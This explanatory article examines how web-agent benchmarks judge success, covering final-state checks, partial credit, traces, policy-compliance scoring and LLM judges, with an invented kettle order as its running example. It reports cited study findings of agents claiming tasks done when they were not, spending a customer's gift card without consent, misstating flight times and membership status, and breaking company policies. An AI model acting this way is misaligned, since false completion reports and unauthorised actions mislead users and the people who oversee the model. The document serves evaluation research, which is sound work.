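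Typed comparison replaces substring matching. The software treats a stored value as a date, a sum of money, a web address or some other type, and converts the agent's answer to the same form before comparing them. In ServiceNow's example, an agent reports monthly order counts for "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The software converts these to full month names in lower case, and they match the stored answer. Typed comparison also prevents some wrong acceptances, because 163 and 63 are different numbers even though "163" contains "63".

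Agents also have to report, in a fixed structure, what type of task they performed, whether they succeeded, and what data they found, so the check can detect an agent that opens the right page but never retrieves the data. If they failed, they choose a specific error code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the single "N/A" used in the original benchmark.

ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* illustrates the need for structured answers with a task that asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Different agents interpreted "full address" differently. The new version asks for the name, state and zip code. A better format would have made the old reply that ServiceNow quotes easier to score, but the reply would still have been wrong, because it lists one airport and the new stored answer contains two.

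The scoring of tasks that alter the website also changed. El hattami and colleagues say that they verify the backend state, meaning the data on the server. The released software does this indirectly, by reading a recording of the traffic between the browser and the server. The recording includes each request's address, type and returned status code. Researchers can therefore rescore old runs without restarting the websites, and a redesigned page doesn't break the check. However, a successful response shows that the server handled the request. For a task such as placing an order, that is weaker evidence than the saved order, which the software could instead read from the database.

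The stricter rules can also wrongly reject runs that the old check accepted. For example, a user asks the agent to open their to-do page, and the agent opens it but runs out of steps before reporting success. ServiceNow gives this as a case that the old check wrongly passed. But the user got the open page they asked for, so the run meets the definition of user-goal completion used here.

El hattami and colleagues report that their changes reduce false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent they evaluated. They don't specify in the abstract whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, roughly nine in ten false negatives remain. ServiceNow also expects fewer false positives but gives no figure for them.

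The repaired benchmark has a "Hard" subset for cheaper testing, and its size differs between sources. El hattami and colleagues describe a subset of 137 tasks, 17% of the full 812, that cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* describes the released version, which has 258 tasks, or 32% of the full benchmark, and would save about 68% if every task cost the same. ServiceNow cites the paper for its method without mentioning the difference. Anyone who reports a score on WebArena Verified Hard should therefore give the number of tasks.

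Even a repaired benchmark needs its original data. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia content required for the other 23 couldn't be downloaded.

### Partial credit

WebArena's scripts give each run a pass or a fail. Other scoring methods give partial credit, which separates an agent that nearly finished from one that never found the right page. A common way to do this is to divide the task into conditions and average them:

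reward = conditions met ÷ conditions tested

For the kettle order, a script could test six conditions: the item is a kettle, it is blue, it costs under $30, the quantity is one, the delivery address is the customer's home, and the agent has placed the order. If the agent gets everything right but stops before pressing the final button, it meets five of the six conditions and receives a reward of 5/6, or 0.83, even though the customer has no kettle on order.

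The reward is high because it averages the conditions, so the ones that hold offset the one that doesn't. But a correct colour and address are no use to the customer without an order.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Suppose placing the order counts for half of the reward and the other five conditions for a tenth each. The agent that stops at the final button now gets 0.5, but an agent that orders a red kettle instead of the blue one the customer asked for gets 0.9. The task requires all six conditions, and giving one of them more weight reduces the penalty for failing the others.

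Partial credit can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent completes the kettle order in 7 of 10 runs and meets no conditions in the other 3, for an average reward of 0.70. A second agent stops before pressing the final button every time and averages 0.83. The second agent scores higher even though it never orders a kettle, and a developer who trains on this reward would encourage its behaviour.

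Near misses like this occur in practice. Gan and colleagues divided each WebArena-Lite task into subgoals and measured the share that the agent had verifiably met after each step. They analysed 40 failed runs in which GPT-5.5 had used up all 25 actions. On average, each run had met 56.2% of its subgoals at its best point. Eight runs reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%. A reward based on the agent's best progress would give those eight failed runs 0.8 or more. A reward based on the final state could be lower, since an agent sometimes undoes its own correct work.

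If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, multiplying them avoids this. A single failure then makes the reward zero, whether the agent didn't place the order or chose the wrong colour. The drawback is that a run that stopped one click short gets the same score as one that never opened the shop. A benchmark can report the product as the measure of success and the average as a separate measure of progress.

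## Success endpoints: final states, confirmation pages and the agent's claim to be done

Many scripted checks test only how a run ended. A success endpoint is a final event or state that researchers take as a sign of success, and there are three kinds. The agent's stop action is its claim to have finished. The site's success message, such as a confirmation page or a success response from the server, reports that the request was processed. The stored state is what the site's database holds afterwards.

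In a normal kettle order, all three agree. In these invented runs they don't.

| What happened | Agent stopped as "done" | Site reported success | Stored order | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent filled in the address form, took it for the last step and stopped | Yes | No | None | No |
| The confirmation page appeared, but the server never saved the order | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| The agent left the office address selected at checkout | Yes | Yes | One blue kettle, to the office | No |
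| The agent placed the right order, then kept browsing until it ran out of steps | No | Yes | One blue kettle, to the home address | Yes |

The stored state is the strongest evidence of the three, because the shop ships orders from the records in its database. But in the third run, checking the stored state reveals the mistake only if the check includes the address.

### Comparing the final state with accepted goals

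Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, give a precise version of the final-state test. Their agents see video from a camera that the user wears, such as one in smart glasses, and work on local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. For example, a user who is making a snack might ask the agent to add the tortillas they are using to an online cart. The scoring rule is:

success = 1 if N(x) = N(g) for at least one accepted goal state g, and 0 otherwise

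Here x is the state of the website when the run ends, and N is a normalisation step that reduces a state to the selected items, their quantities and any other fields the task requires. N ignores the order in which the site displays the items and converts equivalent packages into the units the user asked for, so a four-pack can equal four single cans if the task writer has registered the two as equivalent.

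For the kettle order, the check could compare the product, quantity and delivery address, so the accepted goal would be one blue kettle sent to the home address. If two sellers offer the same kettle for under $30, the task writer needs two accepted goals, and a run passes if it matches either. If the task writer forgets the second seller, the check rejects a correct order from that seller. Chen and colleagues had two people review 40 tasks, partly to see whether the accepted goals covered the reasonable alternatives. Both reviewers approved 36.

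Leaving a field out has the opposite effect. Without the address, the office order and the home order normalise to the same thing, so the check accepts both. If N keeps only the kettles in an order, it drops the protection plan before the comparison. Chen and colleagues tested their own checker for this mistake by adding unrelated items to accepted states, and it rejected the altered states. It also rejected states with a missing item, a wrong quantity or an outdated choice, unless the altered state matched another accepted goal.

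Chen and colleagues' experiments show why extra items matter. They ran each of 98 tasks in two ways, with the user changing the request either while the agent was working or after it had declared itself finished. Across three models, the agent succeeded with the earlier change but failed with the later one in 60 cases. In 36 of those, a check that looked only for the right item would have passed the agent, because the final state contained a complete answer to the new request plus something extra, usually a choice left over from the old request.

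Requiring an exact match can be too strict, though. In one task, the user asked for a repainting tutorial and then for one that also covered surface preparation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra saved a suitable second tutorial but left the first in the playlist, so it failed. Many users wouldn't mind an extra video, but an extra item in a shopping order would cost them money.

A matching final state can also result from luck. Another user asked for the candy "right next to" a blue bag, but the bag had a different candy on each side. Terra asked which one the user meant. Three other models picked the correct one without asking, and all four passed. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs on ambiguous tasks like this and found that in 69 the agent chose without resolving the ambiguity. Those 69 runs met the user's goal, but they are poor evidence that the agent would meet it again.

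### Comparing the whole change in state

REAL, by Garg and colleagues, instead checks the difference between the states before and after a run. This is easier when the account already has a history. If the kettle customer has placed 40 earlier orders, an exact match on the full order list would require the accepted goal to include all 40, while the difference contains only the new order.

The result still depends on what the stored expectations cover. If they mention only a new order for a blue kettle, a second new order for a toaster can go unnoticed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two lists for each task: obligations, which are changes the agent must make, and invariants, which are parts of the site it must leave alone. The checker finds every record created, updated or deleted during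 the run and tests these changes against both lists.

In one task, the agent must put the cheapest item from an electronics category in the cart. The obligation, or required change, is one new cart entry for the right product, with a quantity of one. The invariants are the things that must stay unchanged, which here are the other items in the cart and the user's addresses, payment methods, orders and returns. A run passes only if it meets every obligation and breaks no invariant. When a task has several targets, the checker matches each one to a different change, so an agent that should place two different orders can't pass by placing the same one twice.

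Testing for a change causes a problem when the state the user wants already exists. Suppose the customer asks the agent to make sure their home address is the default, and it already is. The agent should change nothing, but a checker that expects an update would reject the run. The task writer has to make the checker accept an unchanged state in such cases.

### When agents stop too early

Yin and colleagues used their checker to measure how often agents declare a task finished when it isn't. They built 519 pairs of tasks on seven self-hosted sites, including copies of Gmail, Amazon and Booking. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered one, with the same instruction and success test.

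They made the alterations in four places. Before the run, they could add misleading content, such as near-identical products, or change stored data, for example by scrambling timestamps. During the run, they could interfere with the server's responses or the page in the browser. Each alteration had to resemble a real failure, leave evidence the agent could see, and allow a competent user to finish the task with a few more actions.

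The main experiment covered six agents that read the page as text and three that saw only screenshots. The alterations lowered the text agents' pass rates by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points. The table below compares how often runs failed after the agent declared them finished with how often altered runs failed overall.

| Agent | Altered runs that ended with a completion action | Share of those that failed | Share of all altered runs that failed |
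|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 99–100% | 54% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 99–100% | 57% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 99–100% | 65% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, text | 99–100% | 85% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | about 65% | 55% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text | about 65% | 58% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 38–51% | 66% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 38–51% | 94% | 94.4% |
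| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 38–51% | 65% | 84.2% |

For the first four agents, the last two columns are almost the same. These agents declared nearly every run finished, so their declarations are almost no help in judging whether a particular run succeeded. Declarations from the two Claude text agents are a little more informative. Of the runs that Opus 4.7 declared finished, 45% succeeded, compared with 32% of all its runs.

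Yin and colleagues call the third column a false positive rate, but it is one minus precision. Based on the published figures, the actual false positive rate is at least 97% for the first four agents.

These numbers don't show how often agents stop too early on ordinary websites, because Yin and colleagues designed the alterations to cause trouble. Some of the altered tasks were also hard for people, who passed 66.4% of a sample of 140 at the first attempt and 75.0% when they immediately tried again. But the agents also had trouble on the normal sites, where the first four passed between 33% and 72% of tasks. Agents also falsely claim success in customer-service and app tasks.

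In one group of alterations, the software intercepts a request, such as "add this to the cart", and returns a success response without passing the request on, so the site's message doesn't match the stored state. Sometimes the page also displays a "Saved" banner. The software lets later requests through, so the agent can recover by reloading the cart or order, noticing that nothing has changed and trying again. The text agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this kind of alteration.

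In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the Amazon copy. It submitted the return, received the false success response and declared the task finished at its fifth step. It never checked the order status, which would have shown that no return existed. The same agent passed the task on the normal site.

The prompt for the text agents already told them to verify that the task was complete before reporting it, so the instruction alone wasn't enough. A scoring script can also mistake a false success response for a real one. WebArena Verified, for example, scores changes to a site from recorded network traffic, where the two responses look the same. Comparing the stored order before and after the run would show that nothing had changed.

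However, false success responses account for only 354 of the text agents' 2,091 failed runs. In many others, the agent chose a decoy or missed one of several required changes, and the site accurately confirmed what the agent had done. A user who trusted the confirmation page would wrongly conclude that the task was done in those cases too, because the page confirms an action the user didn't ask for.

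In the same experiment, the text agents passed 1,023 altered runs. In another 330, they met every obligation but broke an invariant, usually by changing something they should have left alone. Without the invariants, the checker would have accepted at least 1,353 runs, about a quarter of which broke an invariant.

### Credit for stopping before the final action

Some scoring rules deliberately give credit for an endpoint the agent hasn't reached. Under a "safe pass" rule, a run counts as a success if the agent reaches the final decision but doesn't commit. In the kettle task, that means reaching the checkout page with the right product and address but not pressing "Place order".

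A purchase, message or booking on a live site may be hard to take back, so for safety some agents stop at such points and return control to the user. A benchmark that required the purchase would penalise an agent for asking permission and reward one that spent the money without asking. Rosset and colleagues' "critical point" rule avoids this.

A benchmark can also avoid the conflict by choosing tasks with a harmless last step. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on ten self-hosted sites, using tasks that end at "non-critical terminal points", such as starring a repository or reacting to a message. Even so, one of its case studies attributes a failure to a safeguard rather than to a lack of competence.

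Their results show separately whether the agent found the right item before committing and whether it then completed the task. This gives a rough idea of how much a rule that rewards arrival could add to a score.

| Agent | Found the right item | Completed the task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 35.7% | 11.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 34.4% | 8.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 37.1% | 12.1 |
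| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 58.2% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 82.7% | 6.7 |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 85.3% | 5.7 |

The gap is larger for most of the weaker agents, so giving credit for reaching the right place would make them look closer to the strong ones than they are. The comparison is only approximate, because an agent has to find the right item before it reaches the final button. An agent can also reach the right place and then do the wrong thing. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, GUI-Owl found the right person's message but reacted with the wrong emoji.

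Safe passes are hard to score mainly because a cautious agent and an incompetent one can leave the site's database in the same state. One agent fills in the checkout page and asks the customer to confirm. Another fills in the same page and mistakenly reports that it has placed the order. A fair rule would therefore give credit only if the agent tells the user that the order is still waiting for confirmation. Even then, the order has not been placed, so a benchmark should count safe passes separately from completed tasks.

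### Credit for an earlier agent's work

If nobody resets the site between runs, a final-state check can also credit an agent with an order that an earlier agent placed. Comparing the site's state before and after the run avoids this error, because the old order appears in both.

Yin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both start each run from a fresh state, but some researchers don't. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of showing a web page to an agent, using tasks from WebArena and VisualWebArena. They report that in their setup the site's state "accumulates rather than resets".

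Wei and colleagues repeated some runs under the same conditions to see how stable the results were. With a large hosted model, 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, compared with 6.0% for a smaller model on their own machines. The smaller model gave identical outputs when they replayed individual steps, so its varying results must have come from something outside the model, such as the site's state, the time of day or an expired login. They don't estimate how much each of these contributed, so the effect of leftover state could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

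Changes left over from an earlier run can also make a good agent fail. If a red kettle is still in the cart, an agent that adds a blue one and checks out will order both. The agent should have looked at the cart, but it would have passed on a clean site.

Sometimes the starting state satisfies the check even on a clean site. Wei and colleagues excluded one forum task for this reason. It asked the agent to subscribe to something, but the script only tested that three forums were absent from the sidebar. They were absent from the start, so an agent that did nothing received full marks. Benchmark designers can find such tasks by running the scoring script before any agent has touched the site, and any task that already passes needs a better check.

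### Right state, wrong ending

An agent may also reach the right state and then fail to stop, as in the last row of the kettle table. Benchmarks differ on whether this counts as success. Yin and colleagues score the stored state however the run ends, so an agent that finishes the task and then runs out of steps gets full credit. Full credit fits the definition of user-goal completion, since the customer's kettle is on its way. But WebArena Verified expects the agent to report its result.

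In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the limit of 40 actions ended fewer than 1% of the text agents' altered runs. The screenshot agents got stuck more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72% of the classified failures involved repeating the same action at least five times in a row. Those agents mostly got stuck before they had finished, so stopping them earlier would not have helped.

Other agents reach the point where they should act but keep looking around. Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs that passed through the same state. In some pairs, only the successful agent took the final action there. OpenAI's agent spent 64% of its extra actions opening item pages and 32% searching, which suggests it was still gathering evidence. Fara-7B and GUI-Owl spent about half of theirs moving between pages.

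Undoing correct work is the more damaging mistake. An agent might order the right kettle, become unsure about the address and cancel the order. Chen and colleagues include a failure category for errors at the end of a task, such as destroying a correct state without restoring it. Only 7 of the 665 classified failures by their six main models were of this kind, so the mistake was rare in their tasks. But those tasks involved carts, playlists and saved places, and a language model assigned most of the labels.

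A final-state check correctly fails the cancelled order, because the customer ends up without a kettle. Submitting an order twice causes similar damage, because the customer ends up with two kettles if both requests go through. An agent that doubts a site's success message should therefore check the order list before trying again.

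## What a complete trace shows and what it leaves out

A final state can't show how the agent reached it, so researchers need the trace to find out why a run failed or whether a successful run broke a rule. A "complete" trace can mean that the software recorded every step, that the agent performed every expected step, or that the record contains enough evidence to decide whether the agent met the goal. In these invented runs of the kettle task, a trace can be complete in one sense but not another.

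| What happened | Every step recorded | Every expected step performed | Enough evidence to decide | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped with the kettle in the cart | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The agent placed the right order, but the recording had crashed before checkout | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent did everything right, but the server never saved the order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
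| The agent skipped the search by pressing "Buy again" on an old order, and the recording kept only the final order page and order list | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent did every expected step and also added the protection plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A partial recording can be enough to judge a run because most steps matter little to the verdict. For *HANSEL* (2026), two researchers read 96 traces from two web benchmarks and marked the steps containing evidence needed to check the agent's answer. The average trace had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 contained such evidence. Losing even one of those could make the run impossible to judge.

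### Measuring progress step by step

In their review of WebArena-Lite, Gan and colleagues used subgoals to measure how many of the expected steps each agent had performed. After each action, they calculated:

P(t) = subgoals verified after step t ÷ all subgoals

Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t − 1)

Subgoals normally have equal weight. A subgoal counts as done only if the recorded change on the website supports it. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the subgoal counts as not done, so a gap in the recording lowers P even if the agent completed the subgoal.

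The kettle order could have five subgoals: a kettle under $30 is in the cart, it is blue, the quantity is one, the home address is selected, and the order is placed. The invented run below reaches four of them.

| Step | Action | P(t) | Δ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for kettles | 0/5 | 0 |
| 2 | Adds one red $27 kettle to the cart | 2/5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | Changes the colour to blue | 3/5 | +0.2 |
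| 4 | Selects the home address at checkout | 4/5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | Enters a voucher code, and the page reloads with the office address | 3/5 | −0.2 |
| 6 | Selects the home address again | 4/5 | +0.2 |
| 7 | Clicks "Review order", takes this for the final step and stops | 4/5 | 0 |

The run ends at 0.8, and the kettle has not been ordered. P adds to the verdict by showing where the run went wrong. The agent recovered from the reload at step 5 but mistook the review page for a confirmation at step 7. Gan and colleagues also record the highest value of P reached so far, so that a later mistake doesn't hide earlier success. If an agent placed the order and then cancelled it, the highest value would stay at 1 while P fell.

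An agent's own estimate of its progress is much less reliable. The agents in this review recorded one in their written memory. In the best setting, 102 runs still counted as failures after the reviewers had corrected the script's mistakes. The agent had estimated at least 80% completion in 18 of them and 100% in seven. Gan and colleagues found high estimates in runs where the agent had missed a click, left a form unsaved or never given a final answer.

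An agent's claim of 100% progress sometimes has a basis. In one run, the agent had worked out the requested driving time by its fourth step and noted full progress, but then wrote its final action in an invalid format. The reviewers therefore used the notes to decide where to look and relied on other evidence for the verdict. They ranked the website's state first, followed by screenshots, the results of actions, the final answer and the agent's memory, which could never override what the website showed.

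### What the recording misses

Even a recording of every step covers only what reached the browser. Several facts that decide whether the customer gets the kettle can lie outside it:

- A change after the last screenshot: the shop accepts the order, then cancels it a minute later because the bank declines the card.
- Content outside the visible part of the page: the office address appears further down the confirmation page, and the agent never scrolls to it.
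- A rejection on the server: the page displays a confirmation, but the database refuses the order.
- An effect in another account: the customer also wants the shop to email their sister about the kettle, and only the sister's inbox shows whether the message arrived.

If the software saved the page's structure as well as a screenshot, a reviewer may be able to recover content that was out of view. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a shopping run whose last screenshot shows cheap shoes, but the accessibility tree lists prices above the user's limit and shows that the page is a keyword search, not the category page.

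But the saved text can have gaps too, because a trace can record every step without keeping everything each step returned. *AJ-Bench* (2026) warns its judge that a long accessibility tree may contain only the first part of the page, and tells it to assume nothing about the rest. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) found clipped tool output in 20,839 of 67,074 public traces (31%) from OpenHands, a system for software agents. The rate for browser traces could be quite different.

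A saved page structure doesn't help with a server rejection, because the page itself is wrong. *EnvOS* (2026) therefore says the page the server sent, the page that reached the agent and the transaction the database saved each need their own record. A server log can't prove that the agent received a page, and the agent may have ignored a page even if its delivery was recorded.

The reviewer can learn what the database saved only with access to the system where the agent worked. In one *VeriCUA* example, an agent queued media in the requested order, but only the app's database could confirm this. Two other judging methods wrongly failed the run. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of exporting a document. The recorded action shows that the agent attempted the export, a file check shows whether a file exists, and opening the file shows what it contains.

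### Removing the screenshots

To test how much the screenshots in a trace matter, Dong and colleagues had the two language models that judged the 150 runs in their audit judge them again without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts (8%) and Claude Sonnet changed 13 (9%). Agreement between the judges fell from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60.

Many of the changes were probably for the worse, since both judges found fewer of the successes that the benchmarks' scripts had missed when they had no screenshots. Without screenshots, a judge has to rely on what the agent wrote and did, and has little basis for overturning a recorded failure.

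However, the test doesn't show that screenshots are better than other page evidence, because the judges received no page text in their place.

### A correct result by a forbidden route

A trace can also reveal a problem in a run that ended in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if the benchmark credits it even though the agent broke a rule or misled someone along the way. In a false success, by contrast, the agent claims to have finished but the benchmark fails the run. Advani (2026) points out in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that no run can be both.

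Cao and colleagues studied τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. The agent uses software tools instead of a browser and has a written company policy to follow. They multiplied the benchmark's success score by six further scores, each 1 or 0, so a single violation reduces the result to zero. The six conditions are that the agent:

- followed the policy;
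- described the policy correctly;
- did what it said it had done;
- reported data correctly;
- respected the customer's stated wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

GPT-5 judged these conditions from the full transcript, the policy and the task's reference solution. Each agent attempted every task four times.

| Agent | Tasks | Success by benchmark | Success with all six conditions | Share of successes with a violation |
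|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra conditions change the ranking in retail, where Mistral beats Kimi on the benchmark's score but falls behind once violations count.

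In one airline run, a customer wanted to move a trip to the next day in the cheapest economy seats, with the refund going to a certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, Kimi used the customer's gift card without asking. It also said the connecting flight left at 5 p.m., although its data showed 11 p.m. The new booking matched the expected one, so the run received the full score.

In another, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up, found that she was a regular member, and still described her as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human colleague. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked her up and left the database unchanged.

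The 27–78% range covers more than forbidden routes, because most of the six conditions concern what the agent told the customer or how well it listened. In 50 of the 131 flagged successes on the airline tasks, the agent broke policy in what it did or decided. The other 81 had only other kinds of faults, such as a wrong price or a promise the agent didn't keep.

Some of the broken promises weren't the agent's fault. In one run, the simulated customer approved a $186 booking in a message that also ended the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to place it. τ-bench's expected result was an unchanged database, so the run received full marks. The customer had no flight, so this was a failure wrongly credited as a success.

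Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed 124 of them. That suggests the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) similarly warns that 49 unflagged runs in its own results "are not evidence of compliance".

The rate of "procedural violations" also depends on which rules count, so it means little without a list of them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ², the successor to τ-bench, and found a violation in 48 (83%). But one of its rules forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Few customers would care if an agent did this, and Claude did it in 128 of all 140 runs.

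### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, apply a similar test to browser agents. They attached 3,057 policies to 375 tasks on a code-hosting site, a shop's management system and a customer-records system. The policies include asking before an irreversible action, staying out of certain pages and not inventing data. Their measure is:

completion under policy = 1 if the agent passes every success check and breaks no policy, and 0 otherwise

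Three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but their average completion under policy, which excludes completions that violated a policy, was 15.0%. About 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with one policy and 7.1% for tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. All three agents used GPT-4o, so these rates are out of date for current agents.

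A small gap between the two measures may not mean that an agent is careful. The WebVoyager agent completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% while following the policies. Levy and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to the agent seldom getting far enough for the policies to apply. Their consent check may also overstate violations, because it compares the agent's request for permission with a template and could fail an agent that asks in unusual words.

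Completion under policy can conflict with completing the user's goal. Levy and colleagues rank the organisation's rules above the user's preferences, and both above the task's instructions. Under this ranking, an agent asked to create a public code repository should create a private one if the company requires it, so the user doesn't get what they asked for.

### When the route is part of the goal

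The steps an agent takes matter to user-goal completion when the user has set conditions on them. If the kettle customer adds "pay with my gift card" or "ask me before you order", an agent that ignores the instruction has violated an explicit constraint, even if the right kettle arrives. Some conditions are implicit, such as not paying with another family member's saved card. A side effect that remains after the run also counts against it, but an agent that adds the protection plan and then removes it has not violated anything the customer asked for.

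A run can break company rules and still give the user exactly what they wanted. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* describes a telecom run in which the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. The benchmark scored this as a success. If the customer wanted the line back, the run succeeded for them, but the company would have good reason to object.

Researchers also set conditions on how the agent works, for their own purposes. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gives credit for a software fix only if the code works and the agent used the permitted interface, which in its web and mobile tasks means looking at screenshots. This is a sensible test of whether agents can use what they see, but someone who only wants the bug fixed doesn't need the agent to look at screenshots. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tells its judge that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". That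 judge assesses whether the agent followed a procedure, so its verdicts shouldn't count as judgments of the outcome.

Questions are harder to classify. Suppose the customer asks what the kettle costs, and the agent answers "$27" from memory without opening the shop's page. If the price is right, the customer has the correct answer, but the agent hasn't done what they asked if they told it to check today's price on the site. *EVIDENT* (2026) requires a successful answer to be traceable to something the agent saw during the run. That is stricter than many users' requests, but it separates agents that looked up the price from agents that guessed it, and a correct guess today is little evidence that the agent will be right tomorrow.

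### Semantic state tracking

Reviewers usually have to use screenshots and clicks to infer what an agent had seen before it acted. Chung and colleagues built their ten test sites to record this directly. Each site has a formal model of the possible states, the meaningful actions and the state that each action leads to. When the agent clicks or types, the site passes the input to the model, which updates the state. The site then draws the page from the new state.

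At each step, the resulting record shows the agent's position on the site, including the address, filters and open windows, and the item details the site has revealed so far. Several clicks and keystrokes become one entry, such as "open this repository" or "star it".

This record lets Chung and colleagues separate finding the right item from completing the task. They count the item as found if it was the last one the agent opened before its first final action. UI-TARS found the item more often than GUI-Owl, but GUI-Owl completed the task in 78.6% of the runs where it found the item, compared with 73.9% for UI-TARS. The two agents have similar overall success rates, but a developer would need to improve different skills in each.

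The record also shows whether an agent had grounds for its choice. Many of the tasks include decoys that look right in a list and can be ruled out only from their detail pages. For example, a used kettle might look the same as a new one until its page is opened. If an agent orders the new kettle without opening its page, the final state is correct, but the record shows that the agent never saw the kettle's condition.

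Chung and colleagues' comparison of successful and failed runs at a shared state also covers agents that took the final action too early. These agents had most often skipped opening items or moving to other pages. The smaller agents had skipped a search in 10–16% of these cases, compared with 1–3% for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

The method requires control of the website, so researchers can't apply it to Amazon or Booking. It also removes some of the problems that make real traces hard to trust. Each page comes straight from the model's state, so the site shouldn't display an order that it hasn't saved. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their sites leave out delayed loading and connections to outside services. An agent that never checks whether its order went through could do well on these sites but miss a failed order on a real one.

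## How LLM judges read screenshots and page evidence

Researchers who test agents on Amazon or Booking can't build a state model into the site, so they usually give the trace to an LLM judge. A long run contains dozens of screenshots and a page structure for each, so the judge rarely receives the whole trace, and its designer has to choose what to leave out.

### Two widely used judges

The WebVoyager judge (He et al.) is a model that can read images and reaches its verdict in one step. It receives the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the run, then labels the run a success or a failure. The original method uses every screenshot, but some researchers who reuse it send only the last four or five. Many WebVoyager tasks are questions, so the judge needs the final answer, and it needs the screenshots to check whether the pages support that answer. It doesn't receive a list of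 the agent's actions, so it has to infer from the screenshots what the agent clicked.

For the kettle order, a judge might receive the agent's message "I have ordered the blue kettle" and only the last few screenshots, which show the checkout and confirmation pages. If neither page shows the colour, the judge has to decide whether to accept the agent's claim that the kettle is blue.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced a more elaborate judge called WebJudge. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It works in three steps:

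1. The model reads the task and lists its key points. For the kettle, these would be one item, blue, under $30, the home address, a completed order and nothing else.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold. The product page with "blue" selected and the checkout page with the address should both pass.
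3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

The key points give the model separate requirements to check, so it is less likely to pass a run that meets most but not all of them. Selecting screenshots is a compromise between showing the judge only the last one, which leaves out what happened earlier, and showing it all of them, which can be more than the model can handle. The action list shows what happened between screenshots, such as a click on "Place order".

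Xue and colleagues left the agent's final answer out of WebJudge's input because some agents, such as SeeAct, don't return one, and they wanted a method that works for every agent. They also found that final answers often contain invented details, which led the WebVoyager judge to accept failed runs. WebJudge doesn't use the agent's reasoning either, because some agents, including OpenAI's Operator, don't provide it.

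When the user asks a question, a judge that isn't shown the agent's answer can miss a wrong one. Suppose the agent finds the right page, which lists the kettle at $27, but tells the user that it costs $37. WebJudge could pass this run unless the action list happens to include the answer, whereas the WebVoyager judge could catch the mistake.

Xue and colleagues compared three judging methods on runs by six agents. At least two people had labelled each run, and a third resolved any disagreement.

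| Method | Screenshots the judge receives | Agreement with people, using GPT-4o | Agreement with people, using o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | The last one | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager judge | All | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | Selected ones | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The WebVoyager figures cover five agents, because SeeAct gives no final answer. Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots. On long runs, agreement dropped considerably for the two simpler methods, but WebJudge's stayed fairly high even for runs of 80 steps.

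The choice of model also affected the direction of WebJudge's errors. It overstated the success rate of all six agents with GPT-4o, by 7.8 percentage points on average, and understated all six with o4-mini, by 3.8 points on average. These results may not hold for other traces, since the WebVoyager method did much worse on Rosset and colleagues' runs than in its original test.

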